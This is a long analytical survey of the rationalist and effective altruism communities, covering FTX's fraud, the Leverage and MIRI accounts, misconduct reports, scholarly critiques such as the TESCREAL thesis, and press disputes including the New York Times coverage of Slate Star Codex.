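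FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, a day after the Future Fund's whole team resigned. Alameda had been secretly spending FTX customers' deposits. On 2 November 2023 a New York jury found Bankman-Fried guilty of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. Kaplan put customers' losses at $8 billion. Under the later bankruptcy plan, most customers were due to receive more than their accounts were worth when FTX collapsed, but they missed the subsequent rise in cryptocurrency prices. Bankman-Fried appealed.

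Whether Bankman-Fried's philosophy contributed to the crime is harder to settle. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that he considered himself a utilitarian and did not think rules against lying and stealing were justified. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said, with some qualifications, that he would take it repeatedly. Each bet multiplies the expected value by 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. After ten bets the expected value has risen by 22%, but the chance that anything is left is 0.51^10, or about 0.1%. Someone who finds that risk acceptable might well be willing to gamble with customers' deposits.

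Effective altruism does not require anyone to accept this bet, and most of its leading writers rejected harming people for the greater good. Bankman-Fried also had ordinary motives, since his company was losing money. After the collapse he told a journalist at *Vox* that much of his talk about ethics had been a front, but later said he had been referring to corporate image-making. His statements are therefore poor evidence of whether his ethical beliefs motivated him.

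In March 2023 *Time* reported that former colleagues who left Alameda in 2018 had warned several leaders of effective altruism that Sam Bankman-Fried was dishonest and reckless. Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity for several of the movement's main organisations, hired a law firm, which found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known of the fraud. Both reports can be right, because people could have heard that he was dishonest without knowing that he was taking customers' money. But the warnings should have made the movement slower to rely on him and to praise him in public.

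The company's bankruptcy managers then tried to recover the donations. American law generally lets them reclaim gifts that an insolvent company made in the two years before it went bankrupt, even if the recipient did nothing wrong. A supplier paid in good faith can usually keep the money because the company got something in return, but a charity has given nothing back. Effective Ventures returned about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022, and the Alignment Research Center agreed to return its grant. The managers also pursued Lightcone and the Center for Applied Rationality for about $5 million, part of it connected with buying the Berkeley hotel. Lightcone, which had planned its spending around that money, later settled.

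### The 2021 accounts of Leverage Research and MIRI

Geoff Anders, a philosopher, founded Leverage Research in 2011. Its staff tried to build a complete theory of human psychology and use it to become capable of changing the world. Leverage helped organise early effective altruism conferences, but many rationalists considered it a separate and rather secretive group.

In October 2021 a former member, Zoe Curzi, published a long account of her time there. She wrote that members spent many hours examining each other's minds, often with a superior acting as therapist, and that many also lived together. By the end, some thought they could infect each other with harmful mental "objects", which they also called demons. When the original group broke up in 2019, members came under pressure to sign an agreement about what they would disclose. Curzi described symptoms of trauma that lasted long after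 she left.

Anders apologised for his part in the harm and encouraged others to speak. Leverage then held an inquiry and found that a few of its roughly 40 members had had very negative experiences, while others valued their time there. An organisation's inquiry into itself is weaker evidence than an outside one, but these findings are compatible with Curzi's account, since a few people can have a disastrous time at a workplace that is good for most of its staff.

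A few days after Curzi's account appeared, Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, compared it with her own experience in a LessWrong post. She thought several features of life around MIRI had contributed to a psychotic episode she had in 2017, including secrecy about research, the belief that a few people might decide humanity's fate, and the expectation that dangerous AI would arrive soon. She also described other people's breakdowns.

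Hundreds of comments followed. Some current and former staff recognised parts of her description, and others said it did not match what they had seen. Scott Alexander argued that many of the breakdowns involved people close to one former leader of the institute, who he thought encouraged them to take psychedelic drugs and break with conventional thinking. He later added that the man disputed this. Taylor's account is good evidence of how she experienced MIRI, but no one can determine the cause of an illness from a single case.

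### Reports of sexual misconduct

In February 2023 *Time* published accounts by seven women who described harassment, coercion or assault by men in effective altruism. Several linked this to the movement's social life in the Bay Area, where a man who could influence a woman's job or funding might also be her housemate or want to date her. Polyamory, the practice of having several partners with everyone's consent, was common there, and some women said men had pressed them to accept it. A month later *Bloomberg Businessweek* published similar accounts from the rationalist and AI safety communities. The articles did not name most of the women or the accused men, so outsiders could not check what happened or be sure how many men were involved.

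The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement's groups and conferences, replied that it already knew of some of the cases and had banned some of the men from its events. Later that month, a trustee of Effective Ventures acknowledged that he was one of the men in *Time*'s article, apologised and resigned. The staff member responsible for handling complaints had known about his conduct since 2021 and apologised for not doing more. Effective Ventures hired outside lawyers to investigate.

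The Center for Applied Rationality had failed in a similar way in 2018. A panel it had set up to handle complaints had recommended letting a man return to the Center's events after former partners accused him of abuse. When the former partners published their accounts, the Center banned him, dissolved the panel and apologised. In both cases the people judging the complaints belonged to the same social circle as the accused. Outside investigators would be better, but organisations usually bring them in only after a scandal.

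### Why small groups went wrong

The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan interviewed people from several of these groups for "Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?", an essay published in *Asterisk* in August 2025. Brennan argues that the Sequences attract people who hope to become extraordinary thinkers and help save the world. Many find no clear path, and a few attach themselves to someone who offers one. The harmful groups were usually isolated and spent their days analysing each other's minds. Their members believed that an enormous amount depended on what they did, and they acted on strange conclusions. Brennan thinks groups with practical work and ordinary outside ties were safer because contact with the world corrected their mistakes.

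This explains why the worst harm occurred in small groups rather than among LessWrong's readers at large. The explanation fits Leverage well but FTX less well, since the exchange had customers, investors and competitors, although a few friends who lived and worked together made its most important decisions. Brennan also chose groups that were already notorious. Without similar interviews in isolated groups that did no harm, readers cannot tell whether isolation causes harm or is just common among rationalists who live together.

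Critics such as Ian Duncan blame the ideas themselves. They argue that people who learn to trust a chain of reasoning over convention, and who believe that the future of humanity is at stake, can justify almost anything. Their best examples are Bankman-Fried's bet and LaSota's decision theory. Defenders answer that Yudkowsky warned in 2008 that people who think they have a good reason to break moral rules are usually deceiving themselves. They add that nearly everyone who holds these ideas is harmless, but this could be true even if the ideas made serious crimes much more common. If an idea raised a believer's chance of committing a serious crime from one in 10,000 to ten in 10,000, such crimes would be ten times as common among believers, but 99.9% of believers would still be harmless.

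### Comparing rates

Another reply is that any group this large will include some crime, abuse and mental illness. This can be tested roughly. A review by Jongsma and colleagues (2019) found about 27 new cases of psychotic illness per 100,000 people a year. Among 1,000 people closely involved in the Bay Area community, one would expect

1,000 × 10 × 27 / 100,000 ≈ 2.7

cases in ten years, and somewhat more because most of them are young adults. A handful of breakdowns is therefore not surprising in itself.

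The same method gives an ambiguous result for murder. The American rate is about six victims per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, 3,000 rationalists, about as many as answered LessWrong's largest survey, would account for 1.8 victims in ten years, and 10,000 would account for six. Prosecutors allege four victims outside the Zizians' ranks. But well-educated computer programmers presumably commit far fewer murders than the average American, so the expected number should be lower. All the suspects also knew each other or had friends in common, so the four deaths were not independent and are better evidence about one small group than about the thousands of people who read the same blogs.

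A proper answer would need figures that nobody has collected:

- the number of people closely involved in each year, including those who later left;
- a list of all the small groups in which rationalists lived or worked together, since five disasters among ten groups would mean something very different from five among 500;
- rates of abuse, breakdown and crime in similar communities, such as start-ups, doctoral programmes and meditation centres, with people of the same age, sex and education;
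- members' mental health before they joined, to separate what the community did to people from whom it attracted.

The comparison would also need groups that have been scrutinized equally. Rationalists write at length about their own failings, and journalists have investigated the community closely since FTX collapsed, whereas a start-up can settle a complaint privately and require the person who complained to keep quiet. On the other hand, people who depend on a small circle for work, housing and friends have strong reasons not to complain. An anonymous survey that traced former members and used the same questions as existing studies of harassment in universities would be a practical first step.

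## Academic studies: sociology, religion and intellectual history

Sociologists, historians and scholars of religion have offered several explanations of where the rationalist and AI safety communities' ideas came from and how they spread. Anyone who blames those ideas for the harm members did has to explain this too. The scholars disagree about the origins of AI safety, and few of them try to establish whether advanced AI is dangerous.

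### An epistemic community

The political scientist Peter Haas popularised the term "epistemic community" around 1990. He meant a network of experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy goal, such as the scientists who helped persuade governments to reduce pollution in the Mediterranean. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that people drawn to effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a community of this kind. They studied four sites where it recruits people and produces knowledge:

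1. Web forums and career advice, which introduce newcomers to the ideas and direct them towards jobs.
2. Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, which give members common numbers to plan by.
3. Safety research, much of which appears online without peer review.
4. Prize competitions, which pay people to work on questions that donors choose. In 2022, for example, FTX's Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates of the risk from AI.

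Ahmed and colleagues imagine a student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and follows safety research on the forums in the evenings. The student then notices that the community that shaped these career decisions also influences companies, journalists and politicians.

This is a convincing account of how people can come to share assumptions that few outsiders have examined. Even when the Future Fund offered a prize for proving it wrong, the fund itself judged whether anyone had. Transformer suggests that when safety researchers built their own intellectual ecosystem, they left behind academia's problems but perhaps also some of its strengths.

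Climate scientists and epidemiologists also share values and methods, so the label is not a criticism. But it makes the field sound more united than safety researchers' answers in interviews suggest. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's preferred wide definition of AI safety, Ahmed and colleagues describe only one community within the field.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and Torres trace the history much further back. Their acronym, TESCREAL, stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation of superhuman intelligence fairly soon), cosmism (a view close to Extropianism), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres is a former longtermist who once worked as a research assistant to the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

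For their 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres used texts by leading figures, investigative reporting on money and projects, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism, according to a summary by Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Their argument has six main steps:

1. From the late nineteenth century, eugenicists who followed Francis Galton tried to "improve" the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others.
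2. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism.
3. In the 1990s, advances in biotechnology started a second wave of eugenics, because they made it theoretically possible to alter people within a single generation.
4. The seven ideologies belong to this second wave. They share members, rich donors, a vision of utopia or apocalypse, and the discriminatory attitudes of the first wave, including its fixation on IQ.
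5. These ideologies drive the race to build AGI, although some of the people in the race do not hold them.
6. AGI has no defined use, so nobody can test it properly. Attempts to build it harm marginalised people now, and talk of extinction helps companies avoid responsibility for that harm.

The second step has good support. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a prominent eugenicist, and *Robert Millikan, Japanese Internment, and Eugenics* (2023) independently places him among those who argued for eugenics into the 1960s. But the Extropians, who took up the word about thirty years later, wanted governments to leave people alone, whereas many early eugenicists wanted state control of reproduction.

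The claim about attitudes is partly right. In 1996 Bostrom asserted in an email to the Extropians' list that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur to illustrate how he thought readers would take this. He apologised in 2023. Gebru and Torres also cite support for Charles Murray, a political scientist known for his claims about race and IQ. These examples show that some leading figures held or tolerated such views, but not how common the views were. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute DAIR, describes racism and sexism in the movement to build AGI as a result of its eugenic roots. But people can also pick up racism from the society around them, so establishing this would require comparing a sample of the Extropians' 130,000 messages with messages from a similar forum that had no such roots.

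The fifth step is the weakest. At a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, three decades before the Extropians existed, computer scientists set out to reproduce every feature of human intelligence. The philosopher Seth Lazar calls the thesis "highly polemical" and complains that it ignores other strands in the history of AI. Transhumanism mattered to several founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, but Google and Baidu also had commercial and scientific reasons to build more capable systems.

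The sixth step does not depend on the others. Its point about testing, which Navaie also makes, would be true regardless of anything Galton did. Torres has also supported a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one, which is closer to Yudkowsky's position than to any AI company's.

### Conspiracy, bundle or shared premises

James Hughes, a sociologist who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh replied to Gebru and Torres in the essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They share some of Gebru and Torres's criticisms of the TESCREAL ideologies and of tech elites, but argue that the critics ignore each philosophy's progressive wing and draw connections the way conspiracy theorists do. Hughes and Sennesh later discussed the acronym on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025).

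Hughes and Sennesh are right about the variety. Hughes is a left-wing transhumanist himself, and wants governments to make new technologies safe and available to everyone. But the term "conspiracy theory" is unfair, because Gebru and Torres mostly describe public friendships, donations and writings. Bostrom and Yudkowsky fit most of the seven labels. Writers who aren't hostile to the ideologies also group them. In *The History of AI Rights Research*, written for the Sentience Institute, Harris (2022) treats transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism as a single influence on the debate about rights for AI.

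Harris also searched the text of 270 publications for particular names and works, and found, for instance, that 71 mentioned Asimov. A similar search of longtermist writing for Huxley and Galton could help with this dispute by showing whether longtermist authors knew of their supposed ancestors. It would not settle the matter, because people can mention a writer who never influenced them or absorb ideas without knowing the source.

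In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine with links to effective altruism, Brennan distinguishes what people believe from the premises of the conversation they are having. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay it will be responsible for deaths. Both assume that AI will transform the world and that intelligence descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections would be obvious to a medieval peasant. The acronym TESCREAL, which groups seven ideologies, similarly helps outsiders see shared premises, but it becomes misleading when critics assume that anyone who accepts one of the ideologies accepts them all. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

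Torres still tends to make that assumption. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (November 2026), Torres announced plans for an "anti-TESCREAL institute" and described longtermism as just libertarian transhumanism plus expansion into space, built on utilitarian ethics. Under a heading that calls Dario Amodei a "TESCREAList", Torres quoted a newspaper profile about Amodei's youthful enthusiasm for a book by Kurzweil. Torres was once enthusiastic about the same book and later rejected its conclusions, so having read it is weak evidence of what someone believes now.

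The thesis also leaves out intellectual ancestors who do not fit it. *Contesting AI Safety*, a Tech Policy Press essay that draws on Ahmed and colleagues, takes its account of existential risk from Wiener's 1960 article. Wiener was not a transhumanist, and his argument about machines with the wrong purpose does not rank people by intelligence.

### Later work on whose harm counts

Other writers have built on both *First Monday* papers. The theologian Oliver Dürr adopts the eugenic lineage in *Transhumanism*, an essay for general readers. *Whose Safety?*, the November 2026 paper on anti-Blackness, takes its picture of an insular community from Ahmed and colleagues and its intellectual history from Gebru and Torres. It adds the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter's argument that Western thought treats the well-off white man as if he stood for all of humanity.

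Its evidence is new. A language model sorted the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025.

| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 2,182 | 4,226 |
| Share of all accepted papers in 2025 | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | 0 | 77 |

Only eight of the safety papers mentioned race, partly because the definitions put most work on social bias in language models under ethics. The paper acknowledges this problem but treats the number of safety papers that mention race as independent of the labels, which is wrong because the labels decide which papers are counted. A better measure is the vocabulary of the 254 papers that focus on race, and only three of those papers described racial harm as a safety problem.

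These numbers are not a test of the claimed eugenic lineage, because specialisation would produce the same pattern. They also give a reason for caution about inferring motives from conference papers. Only 28 of the safety papers were mainly about controlling AI, deception by AI, dangerous capabilities or biological risks, which by the same reasoning would suggest that safety researchers are indifferent to catastrophe. Much of their work on catastrophe appears elsewhere, and they might also express their views on race elsewhere.

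The paper's practical complaint is much stronger. Some filters that remove "toxic" text work badly for speakers of African American English, and researchers publish such findings as ethics research even though the filters are safety measures. Developers who want safe products have reason to care about these findings regardless of what Huxley believed.

### From boundless hope to fear of extinction

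The political theorist Apolline Taillandier finds a different ancestry in post-war liberalism. In *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales* (2021), Taillandier examines plans for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), nanotechnology and superintelligence, using mainly American sources from the 1960s onwards. Taillandier identifies three ideas of the posthuman future, called Promethean, spontaneous and scalar. They draw on faith in unlimited individual liberty, in the market's ability to organise knowledge, and in adding up individuals' interests over the long term. These ideas partly conflict, which counts against treating transhumanism as one doctrine.

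In another 2021 work, "From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat", Taillandier traces transhumanism from the Extropians' confidence to its later concern with disaster. Yudkowsky's change of mind is one example of this shift, and Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003) is another. Bostrom's paper shows that the same calculation could lead to both hope and fear.

Bostrom estimated that settling the nearby galaxies even one second sooner would allow more than 10^29 additional lives, most of them simulated on computers. This seems to be an argument for haste. But suppose that humanity's future will last a billion years and that each year is equally valuable. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point then gains 1% of the total, which is worth as much as

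0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10 million years

of delay. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people should therefore care far more about safety than speed. The conclusion depends on counting people who might never exist as much as those alive now, which many philosophers reject. It also assumes that extra caution really does reduce the risk.

Taillandier's approach works well for recovering what writers meant and which political ideas they used. It is less suited to explaining why fear of AI spread to people who had never been transhumanists, many of whom became worried only after seeing what language models could do.

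### Public and inner messages

Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, doubts that the turn to safety was as innocent as the calculation makes it look. In *Effective Altruism* (2023), she calls the movement a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". She argues that its leaders present a transhumanist programme as humanitarian work and talk about the dangers of new technologies while promoting them. She calls this "inoculation", which means admitting a project's flaws in advance to protect it from criticism.

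The evidence comes from the movement's own texts. In 2002, years before effective altruism had a name, the Singularity Institute asked donors whether there was anywhere else "where a small donation would do more good". That year Hughes advised transhumanists that they would win more support by stressing safety and fairness. Gleiberman also finds striking similarities between the Extropians' goals and the projects FTX's Future Fund wanted to support.

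A companion paper, *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (Gleiberman, 2023), argues that most people mistakenly think the movement is about global poverty and are therefore puzzled by its seemingly sudden enthusiasm for the far future.

Gleiberman shows that the goals are older than the movement and that some members thought carefully about how to present them. The claim that the movement disguised these goals is harder to accept. Hughes gave advice, but that does not show that anyone followed it or that those who talked about safety were insincere. Yudkowsky's change of mind seems genuine, Karnofsky began as a critic, and ordinary effective altruists still care about global poverty.

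The philosopher Jeff Sebo (2024), in *The Georgetown Journal of Law & Public Policy*, offers a less sinister explanation for the gap. A moral theory is "esoteric" if it works better when people do not openly follow or promote it. Sebo suggests that effective altruism is partly esoteric, because people who want to do the most good often have to aim at something more immediate. A charity might talk about pandemics instead of trillions of future lives because pandemics are reason enough. He notes that the question is empirical and that he cannot fully answer it. Even if nobody intends to deceive, donors who hear only about malaria nets may be supporting priorities they would not have chosen.

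### AI and apocalyptic religion

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, studied popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec for *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), and did fieldwork among roboticists and in the virtual world Second Life. He found the main elements of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing in the two authors' predictions, which describe a flawed world, a coming transformation and a new existence in better bodies or in computers. He argued that such promises bring researchers prestige and funding.

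Geraci mainly studied optimists. The anthropologist Beth Singler also studied people who were afraid, doing fieldwork online and at events among transhumanists and groups interested in superintelligence. Her 2019 paper *Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism* treats hope and despair as responses to the same imagined future. Singler has also compared Roko's basilisk with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. According to both, people should change their lives because of an enormous reward or punishment they cannot observe.

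Warnings about extinction from AI do resemble apocalyptic prophecy, but it is easy to read too much into the resemblance. Nuclear war also threatens a sudden end to a flawed world, and that does not make the danger imaginary. In apocalyptic prophecies, the end is usually certain and has a purpose, whereas most AI safety researchers think extinction is avoidable and would be meaningless.

It is more useful to ask whether believers change their minds when the evidence changes, and their record is mixed. Yudkowsky abandoned his faith that a superintelligence would be good, but MIRI has kept forecasting disaster despite large changes in how developers build AI.

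Jedlička (2026) makes a related criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, which examines two scenarios in which people gradually lose power to AI. He complains that in both, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He also points out that expectations can influence events. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Altman and Musk's fear that Google would build AGI first similarly led them to create a competitor.

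### The Secular Solstice

The best evidence for reading the community as religious is its winter solstice celebration. Raymond Arnold, a member of New York's LessWrong group, held one for 19 guests in December 2011, and nearly 500 people attended the one in Berkeley in December 2025. People sing together and listen to speeches while the lights gradually go out. Someone speaks in the dark, often about death or the possible end of humanity, and then the lights return with songs about a better future. One of the usual texts is Yudkowsky's "Beyond the Reach of God", in which he argues that nothing in the universe guarantees people a happy ending.

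Members know that the event resembles a religious service. Arnold wrote that he wanted something with the emotional power of his family's Christmas Eve, but without beliefs he did not hold. He also warned that ritual is dangerous because it can strengthen a belief without providing any evidence for it. Many who attend see the event as a humanist holiday about facing hard facts together. Brennan answers the wider charge of religion by arguing that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister about it.

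Whether the solstice is religious depends on how religion is defined. The sociologist Émile Durkheim defined religion as beliefs and practices about sacred things that unite people in a moral community, and the solstice comes close to fitting that definition. If religion requires gods or spirits, the solstice is not religious. Durkheim's definition may also cover some national holidays, so fitting it would not make rationalists unusual.

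Arnold's warning matters more than the label. People who sing with their friends, housemates and colleagues every winter about saving humanity may find it harder to conclude that AI is not very dangerous. But the ceremony reaches only a minority, since most respondents to LessWrong's 2023 survey attend no meetups.

### When the origin of a belief matters

Several of these studies encourage readers to distrust AI safety because of its origins. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports that some ethics researchers think the TESCREAL ideologies undermine the moral and intellectual legitimacy of alignment research. Rejecting a claim merely because of its origin is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Galton, for example, developed correlation and regression partly to study heredity, but researchers now use both to measure racial discrimination.

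*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the critics' own language about millenarianism to twentieth-century Christian debates about the end of history. If religious ancestry discredited an argument, it would therefore discredit the critics' arguments too.

Origins matter when people rely on someone's judgement instead of checking the reasons themselves. Suppose ten researchers warn of a danger, and each is twice as likely to do so if the danger is real. If they reached their views independently, their warnings multiply the odds of danger by 2^10, or 1,024. If nine of them trust the tenth, the warnings multiply the odds by only two. The work of Ahmed and colleagues is relevant because people who read the same forums and depend on the same donors do not form their views independently.

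A warning is not evidence of a danger if the person would have given it whether or not the danger was real. The danger could still be real, but the listener needs other evidence. Anyone can check the proof of a power-seeking theorem, or read what Mythos 5 did in AISI's tests, without trusting the community's judgement.

A eugenic ancestry could matter in a narrower way, by giving researchers a reason to look for inherited assumptions, such as the idea that intelligence is a single quantity or that some people's lives count for less. They would then have to show that a particular argument depends on such an assumption. Bostrom's argument from instrumental convergence, for example, does not depend on ranking human beings.

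## Journalists' accounts, from magazine features to books

Journalists reported on these communities by meeting their members, while scholars mostly traced the communities' ideas through texts. The journalists' accounts depended heavily on whom they met. Access became harder to get after 2020, when a dispute with *The New York Times* convinced many rationalists that talking to reporters was a mistake.

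### Frank and Chivers

Sam Frank met the rationalists by accident in June 2013, when Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute, began talking to him at a New York conference on technology and immortality. A month later Frank flew to California, where he interviewed Yudkowsky and attended a Center for Applied Rationality workshop. He described the trip in the Harper's article *Come With Us If You Want to Live* (2015).

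Frank, a democratic socialist who had been arrested at an Occupy Wall Street march, wrote openly from that political position. He liked the workshop participants' curiosity and the joy of those who had found their peers after years of isolation. He disliked their distaste for politics, and thought that Yudkowsky, Vassar and Thiel took it on faith that corporate capitalism would bring abundance. He also wrote that AI researchers had not agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible.

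Vassar takes up more of the article than Yudkowsky does. He told Frank that only about one person in three thousand still had the skills civilisation depended on. By then he had left the institute to run MetaMed, a company that charged $25,000 or more to review medical research for a patient, so he was an unreliable source on what the institute was doing. The subtitle called Frank's subjects "apocalyptic libertarians", but Frank later told LessWrong's members that he had not written the headlines.

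Frank saw more hope in Ethereum, a system for making agreements without a central authority. He thought it might let groups like Occupy govern themselves without an elite. He interviewed its inventor, Vitalik Buterin, who had already read the Sequences and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Seven years later Ethereum had made Buterin rich enough to become one of MIRI's largest donors.

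Tom Chivers, a British science journalist, published *The AI Does Not Hate You* in 2019. A year later the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Pseudonymity as a trivial concession to genius*, called it the only book about the rationalist community. Chivers explained the argument about superintelligence at length and considered whether the community was a cult. Paul Crowley, a rationalist who worked at Google, told him that he did not expect Chivers's children to die of old age, because AI would probably either kill them or cure ageing. Chivers talked through his resistance to this idea with Anna Salamon and came to take the danger seriously. His book is good on how a sceptical outsider could be persuaded. It has less on money and abuse, and he finished it before FTX collapsed or most of the reports of abuse appeared.

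### The plan to print Scott Alexander's name

In early 2020 Cade Metz, a technology reporter at *The New York Times*, began work on an article about Slate Star Codex. According to Alexander's *Statement on New York Times Article*, the paper said it was interested in his early warnings about the coronavirus. But Metz had found out his surname and intended to print it. Alexander objected that psychiatric treatment suffers if patients can read their doctor's daily thoughts, and that strangers might stalk or attack him.

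In June he deleted the blog and replaced it with a protest, which 513,000 people read. Within days, more than 6,000 people signed a petition, including Steven Pinker and the philosopher Peter Singer. The old posts were back online in July.

Metz defended the decision four years later in an interview with the rationalist blogger ZMD (2024), published as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*. He said that Alexander was influential and that the paper withholds facts about influential people only for a very good reason, such as real danger in a war zone. He also said he had found the name in less than five minutes.

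The name was a poorly kept secret. Alexander acknowledged that some readers had worked it out, according to The Desk (2020). But Metz started with the blog and looked for the name. A patient would start with the name, and would have found the blog much more easily once a major newspaper had linked the two.

The Times's rule was also less strict than Metz made it sound. The Desk quotes Philip Corbett, the Times's standards editor, as writing that no guidelines can cover every situation and that editors try to balance privacy against telling readers what they know. Reason's *The New York Times's Inconsistent Standards Drove Slate Star Codex To Self-Cancel* criticised the Times for applying its standards unevenly. Earlier that year, the Times had let a host of the socialist podcast *Chapo Trap House* appear under his pseudonym, Virgil Texas.

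Gideon Lewis-Kraus wrote about the quarrel for *The New Yorker* in July 2020 without printing Alexander's real surname, which suggests that a reporter could cover the story without it. In *New Yorker Article on the Slate Star Codex Controversy*, the economist David Friedman called the essay perceptive and "reasonably fair", although it criticised some of Alexander's supporters in Silicon Valley for overreacting. Metz told ZMD that he did not think *The New Yorker* had been fair to his point of view.

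### The article of February 2021

Alexander left his job, took steps to protect himself and revealed his full name in January 2021, when he started Astral Codex Ten. *The New York Times* published Metz's article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", three weeks later. The argument then shifted from Alexander's name to the article's accuracy.

Alexander's main complaint concerned Charles Murray. Metz wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself" with Murray in one post, and described Murray's views on race and IQ in the same passage. The post was about poverty, and in it Alexander agreed with Murray that retraining would not help many poor people and that a guaranteed income would. Each of Metz's statements is defensible alone, but together they lead readers to conclude that Alexander shared Murray's views on race and IQ, which the cited post does not support.

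Alexander's reply was also incomplete, since the post did discuss heredity and class. Shortly after the article appeared, an acquaintance published what he said was a private email from 2014, in which Alexander called claims about inherited differences between races probably partly correct. If the email is genuine, it supports Metz's suspicion more strongly than the evidence he printed.

The other complaints vary in strength. Metz wrote that Alexander had compared some feminists to Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Alexander replied that he had meant a particular group he accused of bullying, and that he had long since crossed out the sentence and asked people to stop quoting it. "Some feminists" is accurate, but in fairness Metz should have mentioned that Alexander had crossed out the sentence. Metz also described social links between Alexander and right-wing figures such as Thiel. Alexander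 said he had met Thiel once, at a party, and exchanged about two sentences with him.

Noahpinion's *Silicon Valley isn't full of fascists* quotes Metz's statement that the voices on the blog included "white supremacists and neo-fascists", and argues that the article fed a mistaken belief that the technology industry is right-wing. Metz did not indicate how many such readers there were. The closest figure comes from the 2013 LessWrong survey, which Harper's reported. Forty of the 1,636 respondents, or 2.4%, called themselves reactionaries, a label that covered monarchists and ethnonationalists among others. The survey covered a different site in an earlier year, but it suggests that such readers were a small minority.

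Kelsey Piper, a journalist close to the community, told ZMD that she and Metz had been discussing whether the blog led readers to right-wing extremism, and that she had suggested he check its annual reader surveys. In his article, Metz presented this as a demand that he "somehow prove statistically which side was right". He said he had checked the passage with her before publication. Her advice was sensible but hard to follow, because a single survey cannot distinguish readers whom the blog moved to the right from those who were already right-wing when they found it. Metz would have had to question the same readers again years later.

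Newcomer's *Weekend reading* agreed with two critics of Metz's article but said they contradicted it less than they believed. That is true of the article's individual sentences, but most of the damage came from what Metz implied and left out. Aaronson complained in *A grand anticlimax* that Metz never gave Alexander a few uninterrupted sentences in his own voice, as Lewis-Kraus had.

### Revenge or habit

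Alexander believed the paper was punishing him for embarrassing it, and said people "in the know" had warned him to expect this. The journalist Elizabeth Spiers replied that only a very insular group could believe this, because reporters work on several stories at once and rarely care enough about a blogger to plot against him.

The Scholar's Stage's *The Framers and the Framed* agrees with Alexander about the name and the article's accuracy, but with Spiers about the motive. The essay blames the way the newspaper worked. A former editor there recalled that reporters had to find stories to match a "narrative" that editors had chosen in advance. In Slow Boring's *In defense of interesting writing on controversial topics*, Matthew Yglesias called the article terrible but found Alexander's explanation too conspiratorial. He later wrote that the newspaper's leaders had deliberately made its coverage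 of the technology industry highly oppositional.

None of these people worked on the article. Habit is still a more plausible explanation than revenge, since it would also account for harsh coverage of technology companies that had never embarrassed the paper.

### What the dispute did to relations with the press

Aaronson first wrote that he would keep talking to journalists, even Metz. He changed his mind within days, as he explained in a post in *Archive for February, 2021*. "Don't talk to journalists" became common advice among rationalists, though some told ZMD that they meant only Metz. If friendly sources follow this advice, reporters will hear mainly from critics.

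Others looked for safer ways to talk to journalists. One longtime member tells people to insist on a recording of every interview. ZMD interviewed Metz on the record and published the transcript. Some people were still willing to speak to *The New Yorker* for another feature in 2024, which ZMD and friends thought much fairer than Metz's.

For her March 2023 *Bloomberg Businessweek* article, Ellen Huet relied on women who reported abuse and on people who had left the community, so she did not need the leaders' cooperation. One of the women, Sonia Joseph, had discovered the community at 14 by reading Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. Huet connected the ideas that attracted young people with the power that older men then had over their work and housing. Her method is good for finding harm that a visitor to a workshop would probably not have heard about, but it does not show how common that harm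 was.

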